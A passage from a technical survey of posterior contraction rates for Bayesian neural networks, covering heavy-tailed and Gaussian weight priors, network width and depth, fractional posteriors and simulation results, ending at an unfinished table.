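An example with a single coefficient shows why. Let n = 10,000,000, so that the noise has standard deviation 0.0003, and suppose we observe X = 0.01 under a prior with scale σ = 0.00001. A Gaussian prior multiplies every observation by $n\sigma^2/(1+n\sigma^2)$, which gives a posterior mean of 0.00001 and removes almost all of the signal. Under a Student prior with three degrees of freedom, a coefficient of 0.01 is 1,000 scale units from zero, but its log prior density is only about 25 lower than at zero. Setting the coefficient to zero would lower the log likelihood by $nX^2/2=500$, so the posterior stays near the observation and the prior shrinks it by only about 0.00004. For an observation of 0.0003, setting the coefficient to zero would lower the log likelihood by less than 1, so the prior keeps the posterior near zero.

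The posterior mean thus behaves much like a thresholding rule, keeping large observations and shrinking small ones almost to zero. Agapiou and Castillo plot it for this noise level and four scales. At every scale, it leaves observations above about 0.002, roughly six times the noise, almost unchanged.

Some logarithmic loss is unavoidable with this approach. Agapiou and Castillo cite a theorem of Cai showing that no adaptive method that treats the coefficients separately can achieve a squared rate better than $(\log n/n)^{2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ for every β. This bound does not apply to the block prior of Gao and Zhou because that prior ties coefficients together.

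### The prior on a network

Castillo and Egels give every weight the same prior, $\theta_k=\sigma\zeta_k$, where the $\zeta_k$ are independent draws from a density h. For some constants $c_1,c_2>0$ and κ ≥ 0, the density has to satisfy three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{(H1)}\quad & h \text{ is symmetric, positive, bounded and decreasing on } [0,\infty),\\
\text{(H2)}\quad & \log\{1/h(x)\}\le c_1\{1+\log^{1+\kappa}(1+x)\}\quad\text{for } x\ge0,\\
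\text{(H3)}\quad & \textstyle\int_x^\infty h(u)\,du\le c_2/x\quad\text{for } x\ge1.
\end{aligned}$$

H2 limits how fast the tails can fall, and H3 limits how slowly. The Cauchy density satisfies both with κ = 0, as do Student densities with more than one degree of freedom. Taking κ = 1 allows lighter tails such as $x^{-\log x}$, but Laplace and Gaussian densities violate H2 for every κ. The horseshoe prior, a popular shrinkage prior with Cauchy-like tails, violates H1 because its density is infinite at zero. Castillo and Egels expect a similar proof to cover it.

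The scale, depth and width depend only on n and a constant δ > 0 that the user picks:

$$\sigma=e^{-(\log n)^{2(1+\delta)}},\qquad L=\lceil\log^{1+\delta}n\rceil,\qquad \text{width}=\lceil\sqrt n\,\rceil .$$

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.3, the network has 18 hidden layers of 100 units. With one input, it has 172,001 weights, or about 17 per observation. No weight is exactly zero, and neither the width nor the depth has a prior.

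### The theorem for a Hölder function

Let $f_0$ be a β-Hölder function of d variables, and let

$$\varepsilon_n=\Big(\frac{\log^\gamma n}{n}\Big)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)},\qquad \gamma=2(1+\delta)(1+\kappa)+1 .$$

For any fixed η between 0 and 1 and a large enough M, Castillo and Egels prove that the fractional posterior satisfies

$$E_{f_0}\Pi_\eta\big(D_\eta(f,f_0)\ge M\varepsilon_n^2\mid\text{data}\big)\longrightarrow0 .$$

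If the user clips the draws at some B above the maximum of $|f_0|$, the same rate holds in squared error:

$$E_{f_0}\Pi_\eta\big(\|C_Bf-f_0\|_{L^2(P_X)}\ge M\varepsilon_n\mid\text{data}\big)\longrightarrow0 .$$

The theorem assumes independent inputs from any distribution on $[0,1]^d$, with d fixed, and independent N(0,1) noise. The user needs a bound on $|f_0|$ only for the clipping. The smoothness β can be any positive number, whereas Polson and Ročková's theorem requires β < d, and the prior does not depend on β. The construction also adapts to compositions of functions, to inputs on low-dimensional sets and to Besov smoothness, and a mean-field approximation of the posterior contracts at the same rate.

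For Cauchy weights, γ is 3 + 2δ. As δ tends to zero, the rate approaches $(\log^3n/n)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, the same rate the Gaussian mixture theorem gives after exact balancing. Ignoring constants, with β = 1, d = 2 and n = 1,000,000, the rate is 0.26 for δ = 0.1 and 0.34 for δ = 0.3, compared with a minimax rate of 0.032. Castillo and Egels did not try to optimize the logarithmic factor.

### Why the oversized network does not overfit

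A fractional posterior needs only enough prior mass near $f_0$ to contract, so we still have to check how much the many extra weights reduce that mass.

The approximating network comes from Kohler and Langer's construction, to which Castillo and Egels add the missing bounds on the weights. To reach accuracy ε, it uses about $\varepsilon^{-d/(2\beta)}$ units in each layer, and so about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}\log n$ nonzero weights. It is embedded in the larger network by setting the remaining weights to zero. A prior draw is close enough to this network if every weight is within some tolerance z of its target.

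If a weight has target zero and a Cauchy prior with scale σ, it exceeds z in absolute value with probability about $2\sigma/(\pi z)$, so T such weights add about $2T\sigma/(\pi z)$ to the negative log prior mass. Because errors compound across layers, log(1/z) is of order $\log^{2+\delta}n$. But log(1/σ) is of the larger order $\log^{2+2\delta}n$, so σ/z falls faster than any power of n. Since T grows only like a power of n, the amount these weights add tends to zero. The same holds if the width is a larger power of n.

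For β = d = 1, n = 10,000, δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, the tolerance is about $e^{-311}$, ignoring constants in the bound on the weights. The superfluous weights together then add about 5. Under a uniform prior on [−1,1], each would add about 311, for a total of more than 50 million.

For the nonzero weights, the tails matter. The small scale greatly widens the gap between Gaussian and Cauchy priors, which for a weight of 100 at unit scale was about 5,000 against 10 in negative log density. With the scale of this example, $\sigma=e^{-321}$, a Gaussian weight of 1 has a negative log density of about $10^{279}$. Under a Cauchy prior with the same scale, the density at θ is about $\sigma/(\pi\theta^2)$, so the negative log density is

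$$\log(1/\sigma)+\log\pi+2\log|\theta| .$$

This is 323 for a weight of 1 and 332 for a weight of 100. The small scale adds the same large amount for every weight the network uses, and the size of the weight hardly matters.

That fixed amount also controls the complexity of the posterior. Moving an unneeded weight away from zero lowers the log prior mass by at least 321 here, so the weight stays near zero unless moving it improves the fit by more than that. A spike-and-slab prior does the same by penalizing the number of nonzero weights, whereas the penalty under the heavy-tailed prior is a by-product of its scale.

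The rate has a logarithmic factor because about $\varepsilon^{-d/\beta}\log n$ nonzero weights each add a term of order $\log^{2+2\delta}n$. Setting the total equal to $n\varepsilon^2$ gives the rate with γ = 3 + 2δ. One factor of $\log n$ comes from the depth of the network and the rest from the scale.

### Why a smaller fixed width fails

Kohler and Langer's construction needs a width of about $n^{d/\{2(2\beta+d)\}}$ to match the minimax rate. This width approaches $\sqrt n$ as β tends to zero, so a width of $n^a$ with fixed a < 1/2 is too narrow for functions that are rough enough.

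For one-dimensional inputs, Castillo and Egels derive a lower bound from a lemma of Schmidt-Hieber. Up to logarithmic factors, networks of width $n^a$ and logarithmic depth have a worst-case approximation error of at least $n^{-2a\beta}$ over the β-Hölder functions. With width $n^{1/4}$, this bound shrinks more slowly than the minimax rate whenever β < 1/2. For β = 1/4 and n = 1,000,000, the bound is 0.18 and the minimax rate is 0.10, ignoring logarithmic factors. No prior on these networks can close that gap, because no network in the model comes closer to the worst-case function.

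The required width grows with the number of inputs, even for fairly smooth functions. The construction needs more than $n^{1/4}$ units per layer whenever β < d/2, as is the case for Lipschitz functions of three or more inputs. A user who does not know β therefore needs either a prior on the width or a width of at least $\sqrt n$.

### What the scale means in practice

At n = 10,000, the scale σ is below $10^{-36}$ for every δ > 0, and for δ = 0.3 it is about $10^{-140}$. A draw from the prior is then practically a constant function. Single-precision arithmetic rounds $10^{-140}$ to zero. Double precision can represent it, but not the products of such weights that make up the gradient. If a gradient-based sampler starts from a prior draw, the computed gradient is exactly zero for the weights in all but the last few layers, so it gives no direction for updating them.

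A smaller δ gives a larger scale, but it also delays the point at which the theorem's argument takes hold. The superfluous weights are harmless only if σ is well below the tolerance z. If $n^c$ bounds the weights of the approximating network, this requires roughly

$$\log^\delta n>c+\tfrac12 .$$

For β = d = 1, Castillo and Egels's bound has c = 4/3. With δ = 0.1, the inequality holds only when n exceeds about $10^{186}$. At n = 10,000 it requires δ of about 0.3, so the examples above use that value.

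Even then, the prior mass bound is uninformative at this sample size. Each nonzero weight adds about 630 to the negative log prior mass, about 320 from the scale and 310 from the tolerance. The allowance $n\varepsilon^2$ is at most 10,000 when $\varepsilon \le 1$, so the approximating network could have at most 15 nonzero weights, but a single path from input to output through 18 hidden layers needs 19.

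Castillo and Egels also allow scales that vary within the network. For the weight from unit j in one layer to unit i in the next, the scale can be as large as

$$\exp\{-\log^{2(1+\delta)}(\max(i,j))\} .$$

In the example with 100 units per layer, the scale falls from 1 for the first units to about 0.00016 at the tenth and $10^{-23}$ at the hundredth. The theorem still holds because the approximating network can use the first units in each layer. Castillo and Egels suggest that such scales may work better in small samples, since a few weights can be sizeable from the start. However, the superfluous weights are also larger, so the asymptotic argument applies only at a much larger n.

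The fixed architecture removes one difficulty for samplers, since there are no patterns of zeros or widths to explore. Castillo and Egels suggest that Lee and Lee's algorithm could draw from the posterior, but they report no simulations of their own. They expect Markov chain sampling to become intractable for very large networks, whose posteriors have many modes.

### Unknown noise and smooth activations

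If the noise variance $\tau^2$ is unknown, it can be given an independent prior, such as an exponential or inverse-gamma, whose density is bounded away from zero near the true value $\tau_0^2$. The prior mass condition then also requires $\tau^2$ to be within $\varepsilon_n^2$ of $\tau_0^2$. This event has prior probability of order $\varepsilon_n^2$, which is far larger than $e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}$, so the rate does not change. After clipping, the fractional posterior puts nearly all its mass where both $\|f-f_0\|_{L^2(P_X)}$ and $|\tau^2-\tau_0^2|$ are at most $M\varepsilon_n$.

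The theorem also extends to smooth, bounded activation functions such as the logistic function and tanh. The main condition on an activation ρ is that xρ(x) stays within a constant of max(ax, bx) for some a < b, with a = 0 and b = 1 for the logistic function. Castillo and Egels use this to build a small ρ-network that approximates a ReLU, and replace every ReLU in the approximating network with a copy of this small network. Smooth activations are useful for samplers such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which work best when the log posterior is smooth.

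The imitation needs weights as large as $e^{c\log^2n}$ for some constant c, which grows faster than every power of n. Heavy tails allow this because a Cauchy weight of that size adds only a term of order $\log^2n$. But errors now grow faster across the layers, so the scale has to shrink to $e^{-(\log n)^{3(1+\delta)}}$ and γ rises to 3(1 + δ)(1 + κ) + 1. At n = 10,000 this scale is below $10^{-339}$ for every δ > 0 and rounds to zero even in double precision. An approximation theorem for smooth activations that uses smaller weights could avoid this loss.

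### Returning to the ordinary posterior

At η = 1, the usual proof needs a sieve. Heavy tails already make this step difficult, and the size of the network adds to the difficulty. All weights are nonzero under the prior, so the sieve cannot consist of networks of the optimal size.

Kong and colleagues used the VC dimension to handle the tails in masked networks, which works because their prior switches off most nodes completely. But the network of Castillo and Egels has about $n\log^{1+\delta}n$ nonzero weights, so the corresponding bound on its VC dimension exceeds $n$ and is too large to be useful. Treating the tiny weights as zero does not directly solve the problem, because a huge weight in a later layer could amplify them.

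Castillo and Egels avoid sieves with a technique from *Deep Horseshoe Gaussian Processes*. They give τ² a gamma prior that depends on n, with shape (1 − b)n/2 + 1 and rate b for a fixed b between 0 and 1. With this prior, the ordinary clipped posterior for f contracts at the same rate $\varepsilon_n$.

A short calculation shows how the device works. Write R for the residual sum of squares and v = bτ². Multiplying the ordinary likelihood by the gamma density gives

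$$(\tau^2)^{-n/2}e^{-R/(2\tau^2)}\cdot(\tau^2)^{(1-b)n/2}e^{-b\tau^2}\ \propto\ \Big\{v^{-n/2}e^{-R/(2v)}\Big\}^{b}\,e^{-v} .$$

The right-hand side is the b-th power of the likelihood with noise variance v, multiplied by an exponential prior on v. The ordinary posterior for f under this gamma prior therefore equals a fractional posterior with η = b and unknown noise variance, so the theorem for unknown noise applies.

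This makes the result weaker than it appears. Since v concentrates around the true variance $\tau_0^2$, the parameter τ² concentrates around $\tau_0^2/b$, which is twice the true variance for b = 1/2. The prior is also extreme, with mean 5,002 and standard deviation 100 for b = 1/2 and n = 10,000, whatever the scale of the data. Neither fact contradicts the theorem, which concerns only f, but predictive intervals that used τ² directly would be too wide.

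Castillo and Egels conjecture that all their results hold at η = 1 without a prior on the noise variance. One reason is that Agapiou and Castillo's theorem for the white noise model covers the ordinary posterior, though its proof analyses each coefficient's posterior separately, which is not possible for the weights of a network. The other reason is that nothing visibly changed as η rose from 1/2 to 1 in Agapiou and Castillo's simulations for regression, density estimation and classification with series priors.

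### Lighter tails in a shallow network

How heavy do the tails have to be? Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026), in *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, studied the range between Laplace and polynomial tails in a much simpler network. It has one input and one hidden layer of N units, with the position of each kink fixed on a regular grid:

$$f(x)=b_0+\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}w_k\,\rho(x-k/N),\qquad w_k=\sigma\zeta_k .$$

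Each $w_k$ is the change in slope at the grid point k/N. Only these changes and the intercept $b_0$ are random, so f is linear in its weights and errors do not compound across layers. The approximation rate of piecewise linear functions does not improve for smoothness β above 2, so the results are for β up to 2. They hold for fractional posteriors with random inputs and, after clipping, in $L^2(P_X)$.

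The first result is for densities with tails like $\exp(-|x|^p)$ for a fixed p of at most 1. With width of order $\sqrt n$ and scale $\sigma=n^{-2/5}/N$, neither of which depends on β, the rate for β = 1 is

$$n^{-1/3+0.45p} .$$

For p = 1/4 the bound is $n^{-0.22}$, and for p = 1/2 it is $n^{-0.11}$. For Laplace tails the exponent is positive, so the bound does not imply consistency. The bound approaches the minimax rate as p tends to zero, but for any fixed p it is slower by a power of n.

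This is only an upper bound for networks, but the white noise model has a matching lower bound. With $\sigma_k=k^{-1/2-a}$ and a > β, Agapiou and colleagues show that the rate $n^{-\beta/\{2\beta+1+p(a-\beta)\}}$ is exact for p ≤ 1, meaning that for some $f_0$ the posterior cannot contract faster. The lower bound holds for both ordinary and fractional posteriors. In that model, therefore, no fixed p > 0 gives full adaptation with these scales.

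The second result lets p decrease with n. With about n hidden units, p = 2/log n and $\sigma=n^{-t}$ for some t > 2.5, the fractional posterior contracts at

$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}\sqrt{\log n}$$

for every β up to 2. This choice of p works because $n^p=e^2$ does not depend on n. If x grows like a power of n, then $|x|^p$ stays bounded and $|x|^p/p$ grows only like log n. Over the range of weights that matters, the density therefore behaves like one with polynomial tails.

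The required scale is also much larger than for deep networks. At n = 10,000 it is just below $10^{-10}$, compared with less than $10^{-36}$ for deep networks. Agapiou and colleagues found that such scales still oversmooth at sample sizes of 400 and 4,000, so they used larger scales in their simulations. For the network of width n, they set $\sigma=\exp\{-(\log n)^{3/2}/4\}$, which is about 0.003 at n = 4,000, and p is then about 0.35. Their theory also covers this choice, with a slightly larger power of log n.

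The simulations fit a function of smoothness 1 to data with noise of standard deviation 1/4. The table gives the $L^2$ error of the posterior mean, averaged over 100 data sets.

| Tails | Width | n = 400 | n = 4,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian (p = 2) | √n | 0.857 | 0.902 |
| Laplace (p = 1) | √n | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| p = 1/2 | √n | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| p = 1/4 | √n | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| p decreasing with n | √n | 0.073 | 0.048 |
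| p decreasing with n | n | 0.068 | 0.027 |

The first four rows use the scale $n^{-2/5}/N$. With this scale, ten times as much data does not reduce the error for Gaussian or Laplace tails, in line with the theory. Such a small scale suits only heavy tails, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the Gaussian and Laplace priors. But even with a scale that uses the true smoothness, the Gaussian prior has errors of 0.290 and 0.211, compared with 0.066 and 0.041 for p = 1/4. The widest network does best at the larger sample size, although it has as many hidden units as there are observations. Heavier tails made sampling slower because the algorithm needed smaller steps and therefore more iterations.

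All of these theorems require η < 1 for networks. Agapiou and colleagues prove an upper bound for the ordinary posterior only in the white noise model with Laplace tails, and state that random-design regression and classification remain open.

Agapiou and colleagues also suggest a connection with deep networks that have Gaussian weights. Vladimirova and colleagues showed in 2019 that the output of such a network has heavier tails as depth increases, roughly like $\exp(-|x|^{2/L})$ at depth L. Then p = 2/log n corresponds to a depth of log n, which is about the depth the approximation theorems require. The analogy is informal because the weights in the shallow network are independent, whereas the outputs of units in a deep Gaussian network depend on one another. Agapiou and colleagues knew of no contraction theorem for oversized deep networks with Gaussian weights and left that case to future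 work.

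## Dense networks with Gaussian and other common priors

Independent standard Gaussian weights are the most common prior for Bayesian neural networks in practice, but none of the theorems so far covers them. Kong and Kim proved one that does, for fully connected networks whose width is matched to the smoothness of $f_0$. Their theorem applies to the ordinary posterior and allows almost any prior density on the weights. Earlier work lacked the necessary approximation theorem for dense networks with bounded weights.

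### Why dense approximations needed large weights

Kohler and Langer's network computes a Taylor polynomial of $f_0$ in each of many small cubes. The construction divides each axis into $G$ intervals and each of these into $G$ again, which gives $G^{2d}$ cubes with sides of order $G^{-2}$ and an approximation error of order $G^{-2\beta}$. The network first finds the large cube that contains the input and then the small cube within it, so it needs only about $G^d$ units per layer. It separates neighbouring cubes with ramps that rise from 0 to 1 over a narrow gap of width $1/R$. These ramps have slope $R$, so the weights grow as the approximation improves.

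Kong and Kim state that the largest weights are of order $G^2$, which is probably too low. The network has to be accurate to within $G^{-(2\beta+2)}$ of the edges of the cubes, so the slopes must be at least $G^{2\beta+2}$, and one step of the construction squares them. This gives weights of order $G^{4\beta+4}$. When β = d = 1, G is $n^{1/6}$ and this order agrees with Castillo and Egels's bound of $n^{4/3}$. Even weights of order $G^2$ are too large for a Gaussian prior in that case, because a single weight of size $G^2$ adds $G^4/2=n^{2/3}/2$ to the negative log prior mass, which can total at most $n^{1/3}$ times a power of log n.

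### Sharing the large weights among the layers

Because the ReLU satisfies ρ(cx) = cρ(x) for every c > 0, we can divide the weights of one layer by c and multiply those of a later layer by c without changing the function, as long as we also rescale the biases. For example, a network might have ten weight matrices, with entries up to 1,024 in the first and up to 1 in the others. If we divide the first matrix by 512 and double the other nine, the function stays the same because $2^9=512$, and no entry exceeds 2. Under a standard normal prior, a weight of 1,024 adds about 524,000 to the negative log prior mass, compared with 2 for a weight of 2.

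Kong and Kim apply this to Kohler and Langer's network, where only the first five or six layers have growing weights. Suppose that these layers together contribute a factor $G^p$ and that the network has $c\log_2G$ layers. If all layers share the factor equally, each one has

$$G^{\,p/(c\log_2 G)}=2^{p/c},$$

which does not depend on G. Logarithmic depth is just enough to absorb any fixed power of G, so the theorem holds whichever bound on the original weights is right.

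The theorem states that for every β > 0 and every Hölder ball there are constants $C_L$, $C_r$, $C_B$ and $c_1$ with the following property. For every $f_0$ in the ball and every large enough G, some fully connected network has depth at most $C_L\log_2G$, width at most $C_rG^d$, no weight above $C_B$, and error

$$\sup_x|f(x)-f_0(x)|\le c_1G^{-2\beta}.$$

It also covers the leaky ReLU, max(x, νx) with 0 ≤ ν < 1, which has slope ν for negative inputs. The proof does not extend to tanh or the logistic function, because a scaling factor cannot be moved through them from one layer to the next.

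The constant $C_B$ may be very large. With β = 1, p = 10 and c = 1, as in Kong and Kim's proof, the shared factor is 1,024 before other constants. With the steeper ramps, p is about 40 and the factor is about $10^{12}$. We can reduce the factor by adding layers that only copy their input, since their weights of 1 can absorb part of it. For n = 1,000,000 and β = d = 1, G is 10, and reducing the factor to 2 takes about 33 layers for p = 10 and about 133 for p = 40.

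### A condition that most priors meet

Let T be the number of weights. Kong and Kim assume that the prior has a density π on $\mathbb R^T$ and that for every κ > 0 there is a $\delta_\kappa>0$, the same for all T, with

$$\pi(\theta)\ge\delta_\kappa^{\,T}\qquad\text{for all }\theta\in[-\kappa,\kappa]^T .$$

The prior density may fall at most exponentially in the number of weights. Each weight then adds at most $\log(1/\delta_\kappa)$ to the negative log prior mass, in addition to its precision term. The precision term is of order $\log^2 n$ in a deep network, so the choice of density affects only lower-order terms.

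For independent weights, it is enough that each density stays above $\delta_\kappa$ on [−κ, κ].

| Prior on each weight | $\delta_\kappa$ | $\log(1/\delta_\kappa)$ at κ = 2 | at κ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard normal | $e^{-\kappa^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ | 2.9 | 50.9 |
| Laplace | $e^{-\kappa}/2$ | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| Cauchy | $1/\{\pi(1+\kappa^2)\}$ | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Uniform on [−1,1] | none for κ > 1 | – | – |

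A correlated Gaussian prior on the weights also qualifies if its means are bounded and the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix stay between two positive constants. Such priors are used in transfer learning to carry information from one task to another.

Hierarchical priors, such as a Gaussian whose variance has an inverse-gamma prior, first draw hyperparameters and then the weights given those values. The condition holds if the hyperparameters fall in some set with probability at least $\delta_1^T$ and the weights satisfy the condition uniformly over that set. This probability may shrink exponentially in T, so each weight can even have its own variance. Kong and Kim also name the group horseshoe, a shrinkage prior that gives related weights a common scale.

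The uniform prior on [−1,1] fails because its density is zero outside the interval. Polson and Ročková could use it as a slab because the weights of Schmidt-Hieber's sparse network all lie in that interval. Since the proof uses the condition only for κ slightly above $C_B$, a uniform prior on a long enough fixed interval would also work, but it is hard to know how long is enough. Ohn and Lin had instead let the interval grow with n.

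Gaussian weights with variance 1/r, where r is the width, also fail the condition, because a weight of 2 adds about 2r to the negative log prior mass, an amount that grows with the network. Many users prefer this scaling because it keeps the output of a wide network stable. The condition is only sufficient, so the posterior under such a prior might still contract at the same rate, but the theorem does not show it.

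Without this scaling, typical prior draws are very large. For width 10 and 14 hidden layers, each layer multiplies the variance of its inputs by about 5, and the output has a root-mean-square size of at least 78,000. After clipping to a moderate interval [−F, F], a typical draw equals F or −F at most inputs. By contrast, draws from Castillo and Egels's prior are nearly constant. Both priors have contraction theorems, so the theorems give little guidance on choosing between them at small n.

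### The regression theorem

Kong and Kim consider regression with independent random inputs from any distribution on a bounded cube, Gaussian noise of unknown variance $\sigma_0^2$, and a β-Hölder regression function $f_0$, for any β > 0, with $|f_0|\le F$ for a known F. They clip the network's output to [−F, F] inside the likelihood, whereas Castillo and Egels clip the posterior draws afterwards. The prior on the noise variance must have a continuous, positive density on $(0,2\sigma_0^2)$ and assign probability of order 1/v or less to values above v.

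In the first version of the theorem, the user knows β and fixes

$$L=\lceil C_L\log n\rceil,\qquad r=\lceil C_r\,n^{d/\{2(2\beta+d)\}}\rceil .$$

For any prior on the weights that meets the density condition, the ordinary posterior then contracts at

$$\varepsilon_n=n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}\log^\gamma n\qquad\text{for any }\gamma>2,$$

where the distance is $\|f-f_0\|_{L^2(P_X)}+|\sigma^2-\sigma_0^2|$. Kong and Kim prove an analogous theorem for binary outcomes.

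The theorem has no condition on the tails of the weights because the sieve contains every network of the chosen architecture, however large its weights. As with the masked networks, the VC dimension bounds the covering number. The sieve excludes only noise variances above $e^{4n\varepsilon_n^2}$, which the tail condition on the variance makes improbable enough. The theorem therefore allows Cauchy weights with the ordinary posterior, unlike Castillo and Egels's theorem. The two differ because Kong and Kim's network has about $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}\log n$ weights, far fewer than n, while Castillo and Egels's has more than n.

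The covering condition also determines the power γ of log n. The bound on the log covering number is of order $L^2r^2\log^2n$, or $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}\log^4n$, which requires γ > 2. The negative log prior mass is smaller by a factor of log n and would require only γ > 3/2. For β = d = 1 and a million observations, $n^{-1/3}\log^2n$ is 1.9, and it does not fall below 1 until n reaches about 24 million.

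*Operator-Split Bayesian Learning for Elliptic PDEs with Unequal Interior and Boundary Data* (Oguadimma, 2026) builds on the theorem to study differential equations with noisy measurements inside a region and on its boundary. Each set of measurements has its own network prior, and the boundary data contribute at the rate for d − 1 dimensions.

### Adapting through a random width

A user who does not know β cannot compute the width, and Kong and Kim note that people usually choose it with validation data. Their second version puts a prior on it instead:

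$$\Pi(r)\propto\exp\{-(\log n)^5r^2\}.$$

The rate is the same, but γ must exceed 5/2. The prior does not depend on the exact value of β, but the constant in the depth depends on a range containing β, so the user needs rough bounds on the smoothness.

The slower rate comes from the fifth power of $\log n$ in this penalty, as it did for the masked networks. The covering number grows only like $r^2\log^4n$, so a penalty of $(\log n)^4r^2$ seems to be enough, and it would keep the power of $\log n$ in the rate at 2.

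At practical sample sizes, this penalty overwhelms the data, as the masked prior's penalty does at λ = 1. For n = 1,000,000, $(\log n)^5$ is about 503,000, so moving from width 1 to width 2 lowers the log prior by 1.5 million. With unit noise and $|f_0|\le1$, even a perfect fit could raise the log likelihood by only about 500,000 over the zero function. The posterior would therefore stay at one unit per layer for any such $f_0$. A sampler also has to move between networks with different numbers of weights. Kong and Kim suggest either reversible-jump sampling, which proposes these moves directly, or masks on the nodes of a larger network.

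### Priors that change with the sample size

In all the results below except the last, some part of the prior depends on n.

| Work | What changes with n |
| --- | --- |
| Polson and Ročková | depth |
| Sun and colleagues | probability of a wide weight, narrow variance |
| Kong and colleagues | depth, width, penalty on active nodes |
| Castillo and Egels | depth, width, scale of the weights |
| Agapiou and colleagues | width, scale and, in one version, the tails |
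| Kong and Kim | depth, and either the width or the penalty on it |
| Nguyen and colleagues | nothing |

This dependence conflicts with the usual interpretation of a prior as the user's beliefs before seeing data. It also breaks sequential updating. With a fixed prior, updating in two steps gives the same posterior as updating once, and this also holds for a fractional posterior if η stays the same. Suppose instead that the prior depends on the sample size, and we analyse 1,000 observations and then receive 9,000 more. Under Bayes' rule, the first posterior should serve as the prior for the new data, but the theorem for 10,000 observations requires a different starting prior, often on a deeper network.

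### One prior for every sample size

Nguyen and colleagues show that the dependence on n is unnecessary, at least for fractional posteriors and networks with one hidden layer. Their prior first draws the number of hidden units k from a fixed distribution π, then draws the weights from a distribution that may depend on k and d, but not on n, β or the size of $f_0$.

The width condition is

$$\log\pi(k)\ge-C\,k\log(ek)\qquad\text{for all }k\ge1 .$$

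The prior must not make large widths too improbable. The geometric distribution $2^{-k}$, a Poisson distribution shifted by one, and power laws such as $k^{-5/2}$ all qualify, while probabilities proportional to $e^{-k^2}$ decrease too fast. There is no upper limit on the probability of large widths, because the fractional posterior needs no sieve.

The local-mass condition concerns the weights given k. Write $a_j$ for the output weights and let ω = (d + 3)/(2d). Consider any weight vector θ* whose hidden weights and biases are at most 1 in absolute value and whose output weights satisfy $\sum_j|a_j|\le\tfrac12k^\omega$. For every such θ* and every tolerance τ up to 1/2, the prior must satisfy

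$$-\log\Pi_k\big(\text{every weight is within }\tau\text{ of its value in }\theta^*\big)\le C\,k\log(ek/\tau).$$

The total may therefore be proportional to the number of weights times the logarithm of the precision.

These vectors matter because of an approximation theorem by Yang and Zhou (2025). For β up to 1, the theorem gives a network with k hidden units, error of order $k^{-\beta/d}$ and $\sum_j|a_j|\le C'k^{\omega-\beta/d}$. The constant C′ depends on β and the size of $f_0$, but for any C′ the factor $k^{-\beta/d}$ brings the sum below $\tfrac12k^\omega$ once k is large enough. A single condition therefore covers every target in the theorem. The proof uses larger widths as n grows, and the fixed prior gives each of them enough probability.

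Nguyen and colleagues verify the local-mass condition for three families of independent weights.

| Family | Output weights | Hidden weights and biases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | on $[-k^\omega,k^\omega]$ | on [−2, 2] |
| Gaussian | variance $k^{3/d}$ | variance 1 |
| Student, including Cauchy | same distribution for every k | same distribution |

With one input and 100 hidden units, a single output weight in θ* can be as large as 5,000. The uniform interval then extends to 10,000. The Gaussian standard deviation is 1,000, so the quadratic term for a weight of 5,000 adds 12.5 to the negative log prior density. With unit variance it would add 12.5 million. An unscaled Cauchy density is about $e^{-18}$ at 5,000. Any fixed density that falls no faster than a power of the weight meets the condition.

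Unit-variance Gaussian output weights fail the condition, although Nguyen and colleagues note that this does not determine their rate. Using Kong and Kim's rescaling, we can divide each hidden unit's output weight by $\sqrt{|a_j|}$ and multiply its incoming weights and bias by the same number. The squares of the weights then add only about $\sum_j|a_j|$ to the negative log prior mass. This sum is at most of order k whenever β ≥ (3 − d)/2, which holds for every β if there are three or more inputs. In those cases, standard Gaussian weights have enough prior mass, and the same rate follows.

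For every β up to 1, the fractional posterior contracts uniformly over each Hölder ball at the rate derived earlier, $\varepsilon_n=(\log n/n)^{\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, meaning that the Rényi divergence is on the order of $\varepsilon_n^2$. For β = d = 1 and a million observations, $\varepsilon_n$ is 0.024, compared with 1.9 and 7.1 for Kong and Kim's two versions, ignoring constants. The difference comes mainly from depth, which increases both the precision term and the covering number. Kong and Kim's theorem is better for smoother functions and for the ordinary posterior. Extending the fixed prior to deep networks would require a distribution over architectures, which Nguyen and colleagues leave open.

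### Choosing the clipping level from the data

To turn Rényi divergence into squared error, Nguyen and colleagues clip the draws at 2 plus the largest absolute cell average. The margin of 2 covers noise of up to 1 in the average and variation of up to 1 in $f_0$ within a cell. With high probability, the clipping level is also at most 3 above the bound on $|f_0|$, so the clipping is not too loose. The mean of the clipped draws then has expected squared error of order $(\log n/n)^{2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$.

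This argument needs an input density bounded away from zero, since otherwise some cells may be empty. A second rule, which works for any input distribution, uses at most $n^{1/4}$ cells and ignores those with fewer than about 8 log(en) observations. Clipping may cut off part of $f_0$ in the ignored cells, but inputs seldom fall there, and the posterior mean still converges at the same rate.

### The simulation

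Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on two functions of one variable, $f_0(x)=|\sin(2\pi x)|^\beta$ with β = 1/2 and β = 1. Both peak at 1/4 and 3/4 and drop to zero in a sharp notch at 1/2. The inputs were uniform on [0,1], the noise had variance 1, and η was 0.9. Sample sizes doubled repeatedly from 64 to 4,096, with 50 replications at each size. The sampler allowed at most 64 hidden units, and no retained chain reached that limit after burn-in.

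The table gives the mean integrated squared error at n = 4,096.

| Weights | Width distribution | β = 1/2 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | geometric | 0.00597 | 0.00408 |
| Gaussian | shifted Poisson | 0.00653 | 0.00437 |
| Gaussian | power law | 0.00578 | 0.00400 |
| Uniform | geometric | 0.00719 | 0.00469 |
| Student, 10 degrees of freedom | geometric | 0.00681 | 0.00423 |

The standard errors are between 0.0002 and 0.0004, so the choice of prior matters little at this sample size. It matters more at n = 512, where the error for β = 1 was 0.041 with Gaussian weights and 0.081 with Student weights.

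If the error behaves like $n^{-p}$, we can estimate the decay exponent p from the errors at two sample sizes. The theoretical value for squared error is 2β/(2β + 1), ignoring the logarithmic factor. The estimates below are for Gaussian weights and geometric width, with 95 percent bootstrap intervals.

| Target | Theory | From 2,048 to 4,096 | From 64 to 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
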